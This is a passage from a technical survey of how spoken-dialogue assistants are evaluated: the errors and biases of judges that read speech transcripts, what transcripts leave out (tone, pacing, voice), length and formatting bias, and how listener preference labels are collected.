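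These two measures are enough to work out what kinds of mistakes each judge made:

| Judge | Same verdict as people | One chose a winner, the other a tie | Opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + GPT-4o | 53.8% | 31.0% | 15.2% |
| SageLM | 81.0% | 13.9% | 5.1% |

The transcript judge contradicted people outright about three times as often as SageLM did. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 158 judgments, which would make the gap too large to be chance.

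Ge and colleagues attribute part of the gap to Whisper. They report that it made substantial errors on Kimi-Audio's replies because of their pace and prosody (rhythm and intonation), and that these errors led GPT-4o to favour Qwen2.5-Omni. In their example, a question about coping with stress, the transcript of Kimi-Audio's reply includes "Get moving for many exercises. Get moving for many times" and "Focus on the most unrun." The transcript of Qwen2.5-Omni's reply reads smoothly but claims that exercise releases endorphins "which make you feel bad". Either the assistant said the wrong word or Whisper transcribed it incorrectly. GPT-4o apparently penalised this reversed fact less than the garbled sentences in Kimi-Audio's transcript.

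The example makes it plausible that Kimi-Audio missed some wins because of bad transcripts, but one question can't show how many. It also doesn't establish what caused the errors. The paper's main text attributes them to pace and prosody, while its appendix attributes them to a hoarse voice. Some of the repetition may have been in Kimi-Audio's speech itself. Comparing the transcript with an exact human one would settle that.

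Ge and colleagues had trained SageLM specifically to judge replies, which gave it another advantage. On synthetic replies, where they had filtered out recordings that Whisper transcribed badly, it already led GPT-4o by 7.4 points in agreement on content. On the real replies, it led by 18.7 points. Recognition errors could explain much of the increase, but the two tests also used different questions and voices. The fairest way to separate these causes would be to give GPT-4o corrected transcripts of the real replies and measure how much the gap shrank.

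### When the errors fall on one assistant

If Whisper has more trouble with one assistant's voice, its errors can distort a comparison much more than the number of wrong labels suggests. Suppose assistants A and B are equally good, and each deserves to win 50 of 100 comparisons. A's voice is harder to transcribe, so recognition errors flip 20% of the wins A deserves but only 2% of B's. A then wins 41 comparisons and B wins 59, although only 11 labels are wrong.

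A loses 10 of its 50 wins and gains 1 of B's, which leaves it with 41. Its measured win rate is 41%, and B appears to be clearly better. In general, if A's true win rate is *p*, and errors flip a share *a* of A's deserved wins and a share *b* of B's, then:

measured win rate = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

With these error rates, A would have to deserve about 61.5% of the wins just to come out even.

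Only 11 of the 100 labels are wrong, so the judge's accuracy is still 89%. If the same number of errors were spread evenly, flipping 11% of each assistant's deserved wins, A would lose 5.5 wins and gain 5.5 on average, and its expected win rate would be the correct 50%. Over many comparisons, symmetric errors average out, like the random mistakes in the earlier ranking example, but one-sided errors do not. With 100 comparisons, chance alone could give A a 41% win rate even if the assistants were equal. With the same result over 10,000 comparisons, a developer would wrongly be almost certain that B was better.

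The same bias can affect training, even when both replies come from one assistant. If replies with unusual names or quiet passages lose more often than they should, training on those labels will teach the assistant to avoid unusual names and speak more loudly.

The recognizer can also favour a voice for reasons that have little to do with how clear it is to people. Some speech synthesizers generate several versions of a sentence and use a recognizer to pick the best. Yu and Kang (2026) found in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment* that this selection seemed to work better when recognizers from the same family, such as Whisper, picked the version and evaluated it. An assistant whose developer used Whisper to select its speech might therefore have an advantage with a judge that reads Whisper's transcripts.

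Developers can look for one-sided errors by transcribing the replies with recognizers from two families and checking whether the win rates change. They can also compare each assistant's transcripts with its own text, as Li and colleagues did, and listen to a sample of the mismatches to see whether the assistant or the recognizer caused the error.

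## What a transcript leaves out: tone, emotion, pacing and voice quality

Even if the speech recognizer makes no mistakes, a transcript gives the judge only the words each assistant said. It leaves out the pitch, loudness and speed of the speech, where the assistant paused, and how long it took to begin.

### Properties that text does not record

Each case below involves two spoken replies with the same words. The last column lists any trace the property can leave in an error-free transcript.

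| Property | A case in which it decides the preference | Possible trace in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | The user's father is in hospital, and one assistant sounds cheerful | Sympathetic or cheerful wording |
| Emphasis | The user asks which meeting is off. One assistant stresses "Thursday's" in "I cancelled Thursday's meeting", and the other stresses "cancelled" | None |
| Pitch | Before acting, the assistant says "You want both cancelled". One voice rises, as in a question, and the other falls | A question mark |
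| Loudness | The user whispers beside a sleeping baby, and one assistant answers at full volume | None |
| Pace | One assistant reads out a phone number too fast to write down | None |
| Pauses | One assistant leaves a gap between the steps of a recipe, and the other runs them together | Commas and full stops |
| Response delay | One assistant answers at once, and the other after five seconds of silence | None |
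| Overlap | One assistant lets the user finish, and the other talks over the user's last words | Sometimes a sentence that breaks off |
| Accent | The user asks to hear a sentence in a Scottish accent, and one assistant reads it in an American one | Dialect words |
| Voice quality | One reply crackles and echoes | None |

Pitch and pauses, like stress, can change what a sentence means, so even a perfect transcript can lose part of the content. One Chinese item in the benchmark by Ma and colleagues normally means that an apple doesn't taste very good. With a pause in the middle, it means that the apple is small but tasty. An English item asks the assistant to say "He is your teacher?" with the rising pitch of a question. A recognizer may add a comma or a question mark, but if it picks whatever seems to fit the words, the transcript will look right even when the speech was wrong.

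Delay and overlap are easier to recover, because many speech recognizers can output a timestamp for every word. Wu and colleagues used these timestamps to find Moshi's long silences. Without timestamps, a transcript puts one turn after the other even if both speakers were talking at once.

### The user's voice and the assistant's voice

The sound of the user's voice can matter as much as the sound of the reply. The judge may need information about how the user sounded to determine which reply would suit them. Even when the user's needs are clear, the judge may be unable to determine whether the assistant met them without information about how the assistant sounded.

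*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which each request comes in two versions, with the same words spoken in different voices. In one pair, the user says the city plans to build a mall near their house. If the user sounds happy, the assistant should share the excitement, and if the user sounds angry, it should sympathise and ask what worries them. In another pair, the user tells the assistant it has "outdone" itself with its answers. A sincere user should get thanks, and a sarcastic one an apology and a question about what was missing. An adult who asks how to buy stock should get instructions, while a child should also be told that a parent may have to open the account.

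For some requests in the benchmark, such as questions about gym clothes, the expected reply depends on whether the user sounds male or female. The right reply is more debatable here, since some users would rather be asked than have an assistant guess.

In all these cases the two replies differ in wording, and the judge can read both, but it lacks the information about the user that it needs to choose between them.

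In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) applied the same idea to whole conversations. They adapted 500 dialogues about tasks such as booking travel into two versions with the same words. In each version, the user becomes frustrated after a different failure by the assistant. One candidate reply deals with the first failure and the other with the second, so the right choice depends on when the user's tone changed.

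Five people tried a sample of these items, and each chose the intended reply 88–92% of the time, so the change in tone was clear to a careful listener. On a simpler task with a single emotional sentence, individual accuracy ranged from 62% to 100%. At least one listener did little better than chance, so hearing the audio doesn't guarantee a reliable label either.

For the user whose father is in hospital, a judge reading the transcript mostly misses how the reply sounded, because her words already suggest that a gentle tone would suit her.

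Chandra and colleagues nevertheless asked their transcript judge to rate voice quality and delivery as well as content. They acknowledged in the prompt that some information might be missing and told the judge that "it is okay to make your best guess". In one of their examples, the human annotator rated the delivery of both replies bad and marked the pair "both bad" overall. The transcript judge rated the delivery of both replies good and picked a winner.

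The missing information about the user can be easy to replace. With synthetic requests, the developer already knows the intended emotion and can state it in the judge's prompt. The sound of the reply is harder to replace, because a person or an automated system has to assess the recording.

### What the wording still shows

Losing the tone does no harm when the words convey the same thing, as they often do. "I'm so sorry" is sympathetic in writing too. Yang and colleagues had to filter out requests whose wording revealed the emotion, such as "Wow, that's surprising", and keep neutral ones such as "I just got a call from my boss". They also removed requests for which tone makes no difference, such as asking who the president is, which should get the same answer whatever the speaker's mood.

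For a second test set, the team searched real recordings for suitable requests. They found enough in two collections of emotional speech, but struggled to find recordings in which the speaker's age or gender should change the reply. The benchmark therefore shows that the user's voice can determine the right answer, but not how often it does in everyday use.

Tone matters even less for many tests of accuracy. Only 66 of the 1,079 items by Ma and colleagues are about pronunciation, pauses, intonation or stress. That proportion reflects the team's choice of items, but a warmer voice seems unlikely to make an answer about grammar more correct.

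A transcript judge that infers emotion from words can make the same mistake as the assistant and so fail to notice it. Yang and colleagues report that most of the assistants they tested often guessed the user's state from the words alone and gave tone-deaf replies. If a user says angrily that a mall is coming and the assistant answers "How exciting!", a transcript judge has no reason to object, because it reads the same neutral sentence that misled the assistant.

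### Identical transcripts and expected agreement

If two recordings produce the same transcript, the judge receives the same input for both, so its verdicts can differ only because of randomness in its output.

Miller and colleagues use this fact to design their test items. Take one sentence spoken in two ways, *u*₀ and *u*₁, and two replies, *r*₀ and *r*₁, each of which suits one version. Suppose a transcript judge picks *r*₀ with probability *p*. Because the words are the same, *p* is the same for both versions. The judge is right with probability *p* when the user said *u*₀, and with probability 1 − *p* when the user said *u*₁. Its average accuracy is

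(*p* + 1 − *p*) / 2 = 1/2

This holds for any value of *p*. A judge that always prefers *r*₀ scores 50%, and so does one that tosses a coin. A judge also scores 50% when both replies have identical words, if the developer randomizes their order. If ties are allowed, the judge can call one instead.

In most cases, a transcript probably shows little about the style in which a sentence was read. In the technical report on its Drama 3 speech synthesizer, Fish Audio (2026) compared recordings of four people who each read the same sentences in a default style and several others. On average, whispering raised the recognizer's word error rate by only 0.24 percentage points and a sad voice raised it by 0.34, while a happy voice lowered it by 0.16. Individual transcripts may differ by more than these averages.

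The effect on agreement with listeners depends on how often delivery or voice quality decides the preference. Suppose listeners name a winner for every pair, and the judge must do so too. Let *q* be the share of pairs that content decides, and *a* the judge's accuracy on those pairs. On the remaining 1 − *q*, the judge is guessing and gets half of them right:

expected agreement = *qa* + (1 − *q*)/2

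With *a* = 0.8, a judge agrees with listeners on 0.64 + 0.10 = 74% of pairs when *q* is 0.8, and on 0.24 + 0.35 = 59% when *q* is 0.3. A better language model doesn't help much in the second case. Raising *a* from 0.8 to 0.9 increases agreement by 8 points when *q* is 0.8 but only 3 points when *q* is 0.3. Even a perfect judge of content would reach only 65% when *q* is 0.3.

If the judge is allowed to call ties and does so on every pair it can't decide from content, its half-credit agreement score stays the same on average as if it had guessed, because each tie earns 0.5. Ties earn nothing under plain accuracy, so that score falls to *qa*, which is 64% or 24% in the two examples.

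Chandra and colleagues' annotations give a rough idea of *q* for SpeakBench. The sole annotator named an overall winner in 366 of 497 pairs but a winner on content in only 293. At least 73 of the overall winners, or 20%, therefore had no advantage in content, so *q* was at most 0.8. It could be much lower, since a reply that won on content may have won overall for another reason. SpeakBench often asks for particular vocal styles, so a benchmark of ordinary questions would probably have a higher *q*.

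The annotator picked a winner on voice quality in 282 SpeakBench pairs, almost as many as on content. On delivery, the annotator picked a winner in only 99 pairs, mainly because both replies seemed bad in 383. As assistants improve, more pairs may include one reply with the right tone, and a judge that reads only transcripts would then miss more of the differences that matter.

### When the better wording has the worse delivery

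The judge can do worse than guess when two replies differ in wording as well as sound, because it will usually choose based on the wording even if listeners care more about the sound.

In one SpeakBench request that Chandra and colleagues discuss, the user asks for the alphabet, recited slowly in a deep, authoritative voice like a film-trailer narrator's. Gemini 2.0 Flash recites the letters in a deep, human-sounding voice, then asks whether the user needs anything else. The other assistant, GPT-4o with a separate speech synthesizer, sounds robotic but ends with a joke: "This fall, letters will never be the same."

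The annotator rated the content of both replies as good and preferred Gemini's overall. The transcript judge chose the other reply, which sounded robotic. That choice is reasonable from the text alone, because the joke suits a film trailer and Gemini's closing question doesn't. An audio judge made the same mistake even though it had the recording.

The transcript of the robotic reply also contains the words "in a deep dramatic voice", probably a stage direction that GPT-4o wrote and the synthesizer read aloud. A listener would hear that as a fault, but a judge reading the transcript could take it as evidence that the assistant had followed the instruction. For another experiment, Chandra and colleagues told an audio judge not to favour "verbalized descriptions of tone over actual tonal expression". A transcript judge can't follow that rule because it has no access to the actual tone.

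The formula can include such cases if we let *d* be the judge's accuracy on the pairs that content doesn't decide. Expected agreement is then *qa* + (1 − *q*)*d*. A judge that guesses on these pairs has *d* = 0.5, but *d* is lower if the reply that sounds worse tends to have the more appealing words. The table again uses *a* = 0.8.

| Share of pairs that content decides (*q*) | Agreement if *d* = 0.5 | Agreement if *d* = 0.3 |
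|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 74% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 45% |

In the last row, the judge does worse than chance. This could happen when a developer compares a cascaded assistant that has a strong language model and a plain synthesizer with an end-to-end assistant that speaks more expressively but writes less well. The judge's errors would then consistently favour the cascaded assistant.

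The opposite pattern makes a judge look better than it is. If warm wording usually comes with a warm voice, *d* might be 0.7, and agreement at *q* = 0.3 would rise to 73%. A high score on such a test doesn't show that the judge can assess delivery, because the judge would still fail on an assistant that uses kind words in a cold voice.

### What the labels teach about delivery

Labels from a transcript judge contain no direct information about delivery. Training on them can still change how an assistant speaks, because training on spoken replies makes the whole chosen reply more likely, including its sound.

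Suppose a judge reads transcripts of 10,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair spoken warmly and the other briskly. If warmth is unrelated to the wording, the judge will choose the warm reply about 5,000 times, and training's effects on tone will roughly cancel out. But if the assistant tends to sound warm in short replies and the judge prefers long ones, the warm reply might win only 4,000 times, and training would make the assistant brisker even though the judge never heard a voice. If the assistant instead sounds warmest when its words are kind, and the judge rewards kindness, training would make it warmer.

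Speech recognition errors can also shift the labels. In Fish Audio's comparison, reading with a laugh raised the word error rate by 0.79 points, while careful enunciation lowered it by 1.06. A judge that marks down garbled transcripts would therefore slightly favour careful enunciation over laughter.

*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this can go when accurate transcription is the main goal in speech synthesis. The team used reinforcement learning to train a Korean synthesizer for call centres, with a higher reward when a recognizer could transcribe the speech accurately and with confidence. Twenty-seven listeners then cast 596 votes on which of two recordings had more natural pitch and flow, and the team converted the votes into Elo ratings, which rank competitors by their wins and losses.

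| Version of the synthesizer | Character error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.90% | 1150 |
| After training on the transcription reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| After two rounds of training on human preferences | 3.60% | 1190 |

The transcription reward made the speech more accurate but flattened its pitch. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 396 points means listeners would prefer the original model to the transcription-trained one about nine times out of ten. Training on human preferences, starting again from the original model, avoided the problem with only 200 labelled pairs in each round. The preference-trained model's small lead over the original may be chance, but its lead over the transcription-trained model is too large to dismiss.

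Shin and colleagues' training put more pressure on the voice than most transcript judges would. Their synthesizer read fixed sentences, so training could improve the reward only by changing the sound. A voice assistant can also choose different words, and there is no particular reason for helpfulness ratings to favor monotone speech. The experiment still shows that a text-based score can improve while listeners like the voice much less.

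Some developers add rewards for the properties that transcripts leave out. *EmphTTS* (2026) describes a synthesizer trained with a separate reward for emphasis. But extra rewards can create new problems. When Shin and colleagues added a reward for similarity to the target speaker's voice, the character error rate rose to 42.63%, and the synthesizer often failed to stop at the end of a sentence.

The best tone depends on the request, so a developer can't reward one tone everywhere. Fish Audio trained a reward model on human preferences between recordings and tested it on whispered and normal readings of the same sentences. When the script included an instruction to whisper, the model ranked the whispered reading higher in 62.2% of pairs. Without the instruction, it did so in 10.6%.

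## Text judges' preferences and replies meant to be heard

A transcript judge can also misjudge a reply's wording, because the words that work best on a page do not always work best aloud. Suppose the user whose father is in hospital asks what she has on tomorrow. One assistant answers with a bulleted list of six meetings, each with a time, a room number and the guests' names in brackets. The other says, "You have six meetings, starting at nine with Priya. Shall I cancel them all?" On a screen, the list is probably more useful, since she can look up any meeting. Read aloud, it might take half a minute, and she may have forgotten the first meeting by the time the assistant reaches the sixth.

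### Why written answers can be hard to follow aloud

Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* that listeners, unlike readers, can't skip a paragraph or go back to a sentence they missed. An unnecessary paragraph therefore takes up more of a listener's time than a reader's.

Some features of written answers also have no good spoken form:

| On the page | Read aloud |
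|---|---|
| A bulleted list | The items run together, or the voice reads out the symbols |
| A comment in brackets | An interruption with no clear beginning or end |
| A web address | A string of letters, dots and slashes |
| An equation in LaTeX, a typesetting code | Commands and backslashes |
| "$1,249.99" | Ten words |

*Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) collects advice from radio journalists' handbooks on writing for the ear. The advice is to use simple words, give each idea its own sentence, put the subject near the beginning, and avoid tongue twisters, hyphenated adjectives and too many names or numbers.

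Good speech takes more than shortening text, though. *MOSS-Speech* (2025), which describes a speech-to-speech model, includes instructions for rewriting written answers as spoken ones. They call for shorter sentences, but also for linking phrases such as "in other words" and for "light redundancy" where it makes the answer clearer. A text judge could easily mistake that redundancy for padding.

### The same answers read and heard

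Cho and colleagues wanted to know whether people judge an answer differently when they hear it. They started from a public set of requests and removed those that people were unlikely to ask a voice assistant, such as requests for code. They then sampled 80 of the remaining requests, which included questions like "How do I start running?" GPT-4 wrote the answers, and Amazon's speech synthesizer Polly read them aloud.

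Three people rated each answer on a scale from 0 to 2. Every rater did both a reading task and a listening task, in random order, and could not see the text while listening. Answers that were too long or gave too much information lost as many points as answers that were too short or gave too little.

| Criterion | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
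| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| Informativeness | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |

The differences in the first three rows are not statistically significant, while those in the last three are. When raters marked an answer down for its length, it was too long in 90% of cases. When they marked one down for informativeness, it contained too much information in 87.5% of cases.

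If relevance and correctness don't depend on whether people read or listen, a judge that reads transcripts can assess them for listeners too. But nearly all of GPT-4's answers got full marks on these criteria, which left little room for a difference to appear. The raters also scored one answer at a time, so the survey doesn't show how often listening instead of reading changes which of two answers people judge better.

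### Training on listeners' choices

Developers usually train language models on the choices of people who read the replies. Cho and colleagues built SpeechPref, a collection of more than 20,000 pairs of replies labelled by people who could only listen. To get replies that varied in how well they suited speech, they used three language models, four sets of instructions and three levels of randomness. With the written answers from the original data, this gave 37 sources of replies and 666 possible pairings. Annotators had to play both recordings to the end before choosing one.

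The team then tried to improve two small open models, OLMo and Falcon, in two ways. The first was a prompt, based on the radio advice and the survey, for simple, compact replies without brackets or lists. If an answer had many steps, the model was to give only the first three to five and ask whether the user was ready for more. A longer version of the prompt added example replies. The second way was to train the models on SpeechPref, mainly by direct preference optimization.

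Listeners judged 60 pairs of replies for each comparison. Each method beat the original models, by between 13.5 and 56.7 percentage points. Training combined with the example prompt also beat the example prompt alone, by 19.2 points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon, although with so few pairs Falcon's lead could easily be chance. Replies from the combined method won or tied about three-quarters of the time on average. Prompting also worked on the much stronger GPT-4, whose prompted replies won or tied against its ordinary ones in 88.3% of comparisons.

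The changes in wording differed between the models:

| Model | Words per reply | Unpronounceable characters per reply |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, original | 211 | 9.2 |
| OLMo with example prompt | 109 | 3.3 |
| OLMo with training and example prompt | 96 | 2.9 |
| Falcon, original | 45 | 0.5 |
| Falcon with example prompt | 48 | 0.4 |
| Falcon with training and example prompt | 51 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4, original | 182 | 35.1 |
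| GPT-4 with example prompt | 40 | 0.3 |

OLMo's and GPT-4's replies were long at first and improved as they got shorter. Falcon's replies were already short, and listeners preferred the improved versions even though they were slightly longer. Replies can also be too brief. Asked which nation had once ruled Goa, the trained Falcon model answered only "Portugal", and the listener preferred a longer reply from GPT-4 that added related information. In about half of the cases where GPT-4's reply beat the trained Falcon model's, it was more comprehensive.

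When listeners preferred the trained Falcon model to the prompted one, a better follow-up question was also among the reasons in 37% of cases. Asking "Would you like to know more?" lets a voice assistant keep its first answer short, but a text judge might give the question no credit because it adds no information to a written reply.

Cho and colleagues did not test whether an ordinary text judge would have made the same choices as their listeners. Their automatic evaluation counted words and unpronounceable characters, estimated reading ease, and measured how deeply the clauses in each sentence were nested. These measures did not reliably predict what listeners preferred. With the combined method, for instance, OLMo's sentences became more deeply nested, yet listeners preferred the resulting replies.

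The study's closest equivalent to a text judge was a reward model that read only the words of a reply but was trained on the listeners' labels. Its scores matched the listeners' preferences better than the other measures did, but they exaggerated the benefit of training for Falcon. Falcon's average score rose from 0.41 to 0.86 with the example prompt and to 1.42 with both the prompt and training, while listeners preferred the version with both to the version with only the prompt by just 10 points. Cho and colleagues don't report how often the reward model agreed with listeners on individual pairs.

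Even so, the reward model's performance suggests that a text-only model can learn what suits listeners, at least when a synthesizer reads every reply in much the same way. But the reward model needed thousands of labels from listeners, which an off-the-shelf text judge doesn't need.

### Length bias in text and audio judges

A judge has a length bias if it favours longer replies even when the extra words add nothing. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured this in five text models with 50 pairs of written answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. A similar test for formatting paired the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold type and bullet points.

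Each score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other answer. A score of 0 means no overall preference.

| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
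| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the models clearly favoured longer answers. The small negative scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance. All five could recognize when extra length was useful. When Soumik cut off the end of an answer in a separate test, they chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. The results varied so much among these 2024 and 2025 models that a developer using a newer one would have to repeat the test.

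Judges that hear audio are also biased toward longer replies. Manakul and colleagues took written conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, and converted them to speech with a synthesizer. They then selected pairs of replies that people had rated as ties, with one reply at least five tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other. All the audio judges they tested chose the longer reply significantly more often than the shorter one.

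They did this even though their prompt included an instruction not to let length influence their verdicts. The prompt also included instructions to consider "depth" and "level of detail", which longer replies are more likely to have, and to call ties sparingly. Manakul and colleagues did not test the prompt without the length warning, so the warning may have reduced the bias without removing it.

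The people who rated these pairs as ties had read the replies, not heard them. Listeners might have preferred the shorter reply in some pairs. If so, the audio judges matched listeners' preferences even less than the test suggests.

But listeners sometimes prefer longer replies too. In *MTalk-Bench*, people listened to and compared replies from real voice assistants, and chose the longer one 56.5% of the time. The model judge Qwen-Omni-Turbo chose it 58.6% of the time, GPT-4o Realtime 57.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.0%. The first two figures are too close to the listeners' to show a difference, and Gemini favoured length less than people did. *MTalk-Bench* nevertheless concludes that model judges overvalue long replies.

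These listeners preferred longer replies, while the ones in Cho and colleagues' study said GPT-4's answers were too long, probably because the replies had different lengths to begin with. GPT-4's written answers were well over a hundred words long. In the MTalk-Bench comparisons, the preferred replies were only about five seconds longer on average, and very short replies scored badly. Once a reply was long enough to answer the question, making it longer helped little. A longer reply may also win because it contains something useful, so a preference for longer replies isn't necessarily a bias.

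For preference labels, a judge's preference for longer replies is a problem only to the extent that it differs from listeners' preference. A judge that chose the longer reply exactly half the time would be wrong for the MTalk-Bench listeners, and wrong in the opposite direction for people choosing between two of GPT-4's written answers.

### Formatted text and plain transcripts

Judges' preference for markdown matters when a developer gives the judge the assistant's own text instead of a speech recognizer's transcript. If Gemini 2.5 Pro called no ties, its score of +0.76 would mean that it chose the formatted version in 88 of every 100 pairs. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, so Soumik concludes that the judges' preference is mostly bias and not a response to better readability. Listeners can't hear formatting, so a judge that rewards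 it may prefer one of two replies that sound the same.

A recognizer's transcript removes this problem and makes some faults easier to notice. If the synthesizer reads the symbols aloud, the transcript may contain the word "asterisk" several times. A long list becomes one run of phrases, which is closer to what the user heard.

The transcript can still make a reply look easier to follow than it was. A price that took ten words to say may appear as digits, and added punctuation helps readers, but not listeners, follow a long sentence. A plain transcript also doesn't reduce length bias, because it contains all the extra words.

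Manakul and colleagues compared the two kinds of input on about 7,800 of the Chatbot Arena conversations. Four proprietary models judged each pair from the original text and, separately, from transcripts by Whisper-base, a small version of Whisper. The models were 3.7 to 4.4 percentage points less accurate with the transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 53.1%.

Recognition errors probably explain much of the drop, but the labels may also contribute, because they came from people who had read the original text, including any formatting. If the judge shared their preference for formatting, it would agree with them somewhat less often once the formatting was gone. If the votes had come from listeners, removing the formatting might have increased agreement. The effect is probably small in this data, because the team had filtered out conversations that didn't suit speech.

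### Telling the judge that people will hear the reply

A developer could tell the text judge that the reply is for a listener and describe what makes speech easy to follow. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* tried a rubric of this kind. An accurate reply that contains bullet points, web addresses or phrases like "as shown below" scores at most 3 out of 5. A reply in natural spoken Japanese scores 4, and one with short sentences and conversational phrases scores 5. Replies with partial errors score 2, so a conversational style can't make up for a wrong answer.

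Qwen2.5-32B used this rubric to judge written replies from a model before and after training for speech. It also used an ordinary rubric to judge the replies to a similar set of tasks.

| Version of the model | Ordinary rubric | Speech rubric | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.97 | 2.91 | 326 |
| Original, told to write for speech | – | 2.94 | 66 |
| Trained | 3.78 | 2.97 | 302 |
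| Trained, told to write for speech | – | 3.44 | 78 |

The original model does better on the ordinary rubric, while the trained one does slightly better on the speech rubric. A developer could therefore get the opposite label for the same two models by changing the rubric. But the evidence for a reversal is weak, because each benchmark had only about 35 tasks, the benchmarks used different reference answers, and the trained model leads by just 0.06 on the speech rubric.

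The second row is harder to explain. When told to write for speech, the original model shortened its replies by 80%, and the share of characters that a voice can't pronounce fell from 13.5% to 3.7%, but its score barely rose. The shorter replies may have left out too much, as the researchers suggest, or the judge may have given too little credit for the style that the rubric described. Only listeners could settle which explanation is right. A native speaker listened to the reference answers and corrected them, but nobody compared the judge's scores with listeners' opinions of the models' replies.

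The larger improvement in the last row has a similar weakness. Much of the training data was chosen using a language model's ratings of how well replies suited speech, so the trained model may have learned to produce replies that language models rate as suitable for speech.

Woo and colleagues had a text judge check whether answers to maths, science and general knowledge questions were correct, but had three people listen to each of 60 sampled replies and rate its naturalness, conciseness and ease of understanding. This division fits the survey by Cho and colleagues, in which correctness was the same for readers and listeners but length was not. Checking correctness separately also keeps a pleasant but wrong answer from passing as a good one. Woo and colleagues warn that making a model reason in a speech-friendly style can substantially reduce its accuracy.

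### A direct test against listeners

None of these studies compares a general-purpose text judge's choices with those of people who heard the same pairs, so the size of the mismatch is unknown. A researcher could measure it with SpeechPref by having a text judge label a sample of its pairs from both the original text and a recognizer's transcript, each once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that describes a listener's needs. People should also read the pairs and choose between the replies. If their choices differ from the listeners' as much as the judge's do, the disagreement probably comes from reading rather than from a fault specific to language models.

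Accuracy alone would not be enough, because it can hide a length bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which deals with judges of answers about images, gives a simple formula that would work here as well:

length bias = accuracy when people prefer the longer reply − accuracy when they prefer the shorter one

Suppose listeners prefer the longer reply in 400 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one in 600. Three prompts might give these results:

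| Prompt for the judge | Correct when listeners prefer the longer reply | Correct when they prefer the shorter reply | Overall accuracy | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 340 of 400 (85%) | 330 of 600 (55%) | 67% | +30 points |
| Describes the needs of a listener | 300 of 400 (75%) | 450 of 600 (75%) | 75% | 0 |
| Asks for short replies | 180 of 400 (45%) | 540 of 600 (90%) | 72% | −45 points |

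The third prompt is more accurate than the ordinary one, but mostly because short replies win more often in this sample. An assistant trained on its labels might learn to give bare answers such as "Portugal".

SpeechPref is useful for this test because synthesized voices read all the replies, so the listeners' choices should depend mostly on wording rather than delivery. However, the pairs that developers label for training often come from a single assistant, while Cho and colleagues deliberately mixed models and instructions to get replies of very different styles and lengths. A judge could do well on those pairs and still be unable to choose between two replies of 40 and 50 words, so the researcher should repeat the test on pairs sampled from one assistant.

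## How listeners' preferences are collected and what the labels measure

When a study reports that a judge agrees with people 70% of the time, the meaning of that figure depends on how the people's labels were collected, such as whether they heard the replies or only read them, and whether they had to pick a winner or could choose a tie. The same verdicts from a judge can agree well with one set of labels and poorly with another.

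### Readers' votes attached to speech

Manakul and colleagues made ChatbotArena-Spoken by converting pairs of Chatbot Arena replies to speech. They started from 33,000 conversations, used only those with two turns, and drew the voices at random from a set of twelve. Each pair kept the vote of someone who had read the replies as text.

Those votes contain no information about delivery or voice quality, so a transcript judge loses nothing on this dataset by not hearing the voices, except where speech recognition makes errors. An audio judge that reacted to the voices would be less accurate, and Manakul and colleagues sensibly told their judges to consider only what the replies said.

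A high score on ChatbotArena-Spoken is good evidence that a judge can compare the content of two replies. It can't show how much a developer loses by transcribing the replies, because the labels leave out the same things as the transcript. Measuring that loss requires labels from people who listened.

### Two datasets labelled by listeners

SpeakBench, also by Manakul and colleagues, has 82 instructions, all of which ask for something vocal:

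| Type of instruction | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prosody and delivery | 28 | Count down from 10, starting slowly and speeding up |
| Speaking style, emotion and tone | 19 | Tell a bedtime story about a robot in a whisper |
| Sound effects | 19 | Whistle a tune, then say good morning |
| Pronunciation | 16 | Say the Mandarin word "ma" in its different tones |

A synthesizer also read out the instructions, so the dataset tests whether an assistant can produce a requested voice but hardly tests whether it can detect how a user feels. Thirteen assistants answered every instruction. Four annotators gave 508 judgments on randomly chosen pairs of replies, naming the better one or calling a tie. That averages only six or seven judgments for each pair of assistants, enough to rank all thirteen roughly but not to separate two that are close.

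Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *S2S-Arena*, also test responses to the user's own voice. Their requests have four levels:

1. Only the words matter. The user asks what could be causing a headache.
2. The assistant has to notice something in the user's voice. A child asks how to plan a rainy day and should get advice that suits a child.
3. The assistant has to speak in a particular way, such as reciting a tongue twister at three speeds.
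4. The assistant has to do both. A cheerful user asks it to pass on a message in Chinese, and the translation should sound cheerful too.

Only 32 of the 293 hand-made requests are at the first level. Nineteen Mandarin-speaking researchers with good spoken English compared 432 pairs of replies to these requests and had to pick a winner in each. The current version of S2S-Arena also has 950 generated requests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the replies to those. Testing another judge on those requests would measure its agreement with Gemini.

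Like SpeakBench, S2S-Arena deliberately includes far more requests about the voice than people ordinarily make, so neither dataset shows how often listeners prefer a reply because of its delivery in everyday conversation.

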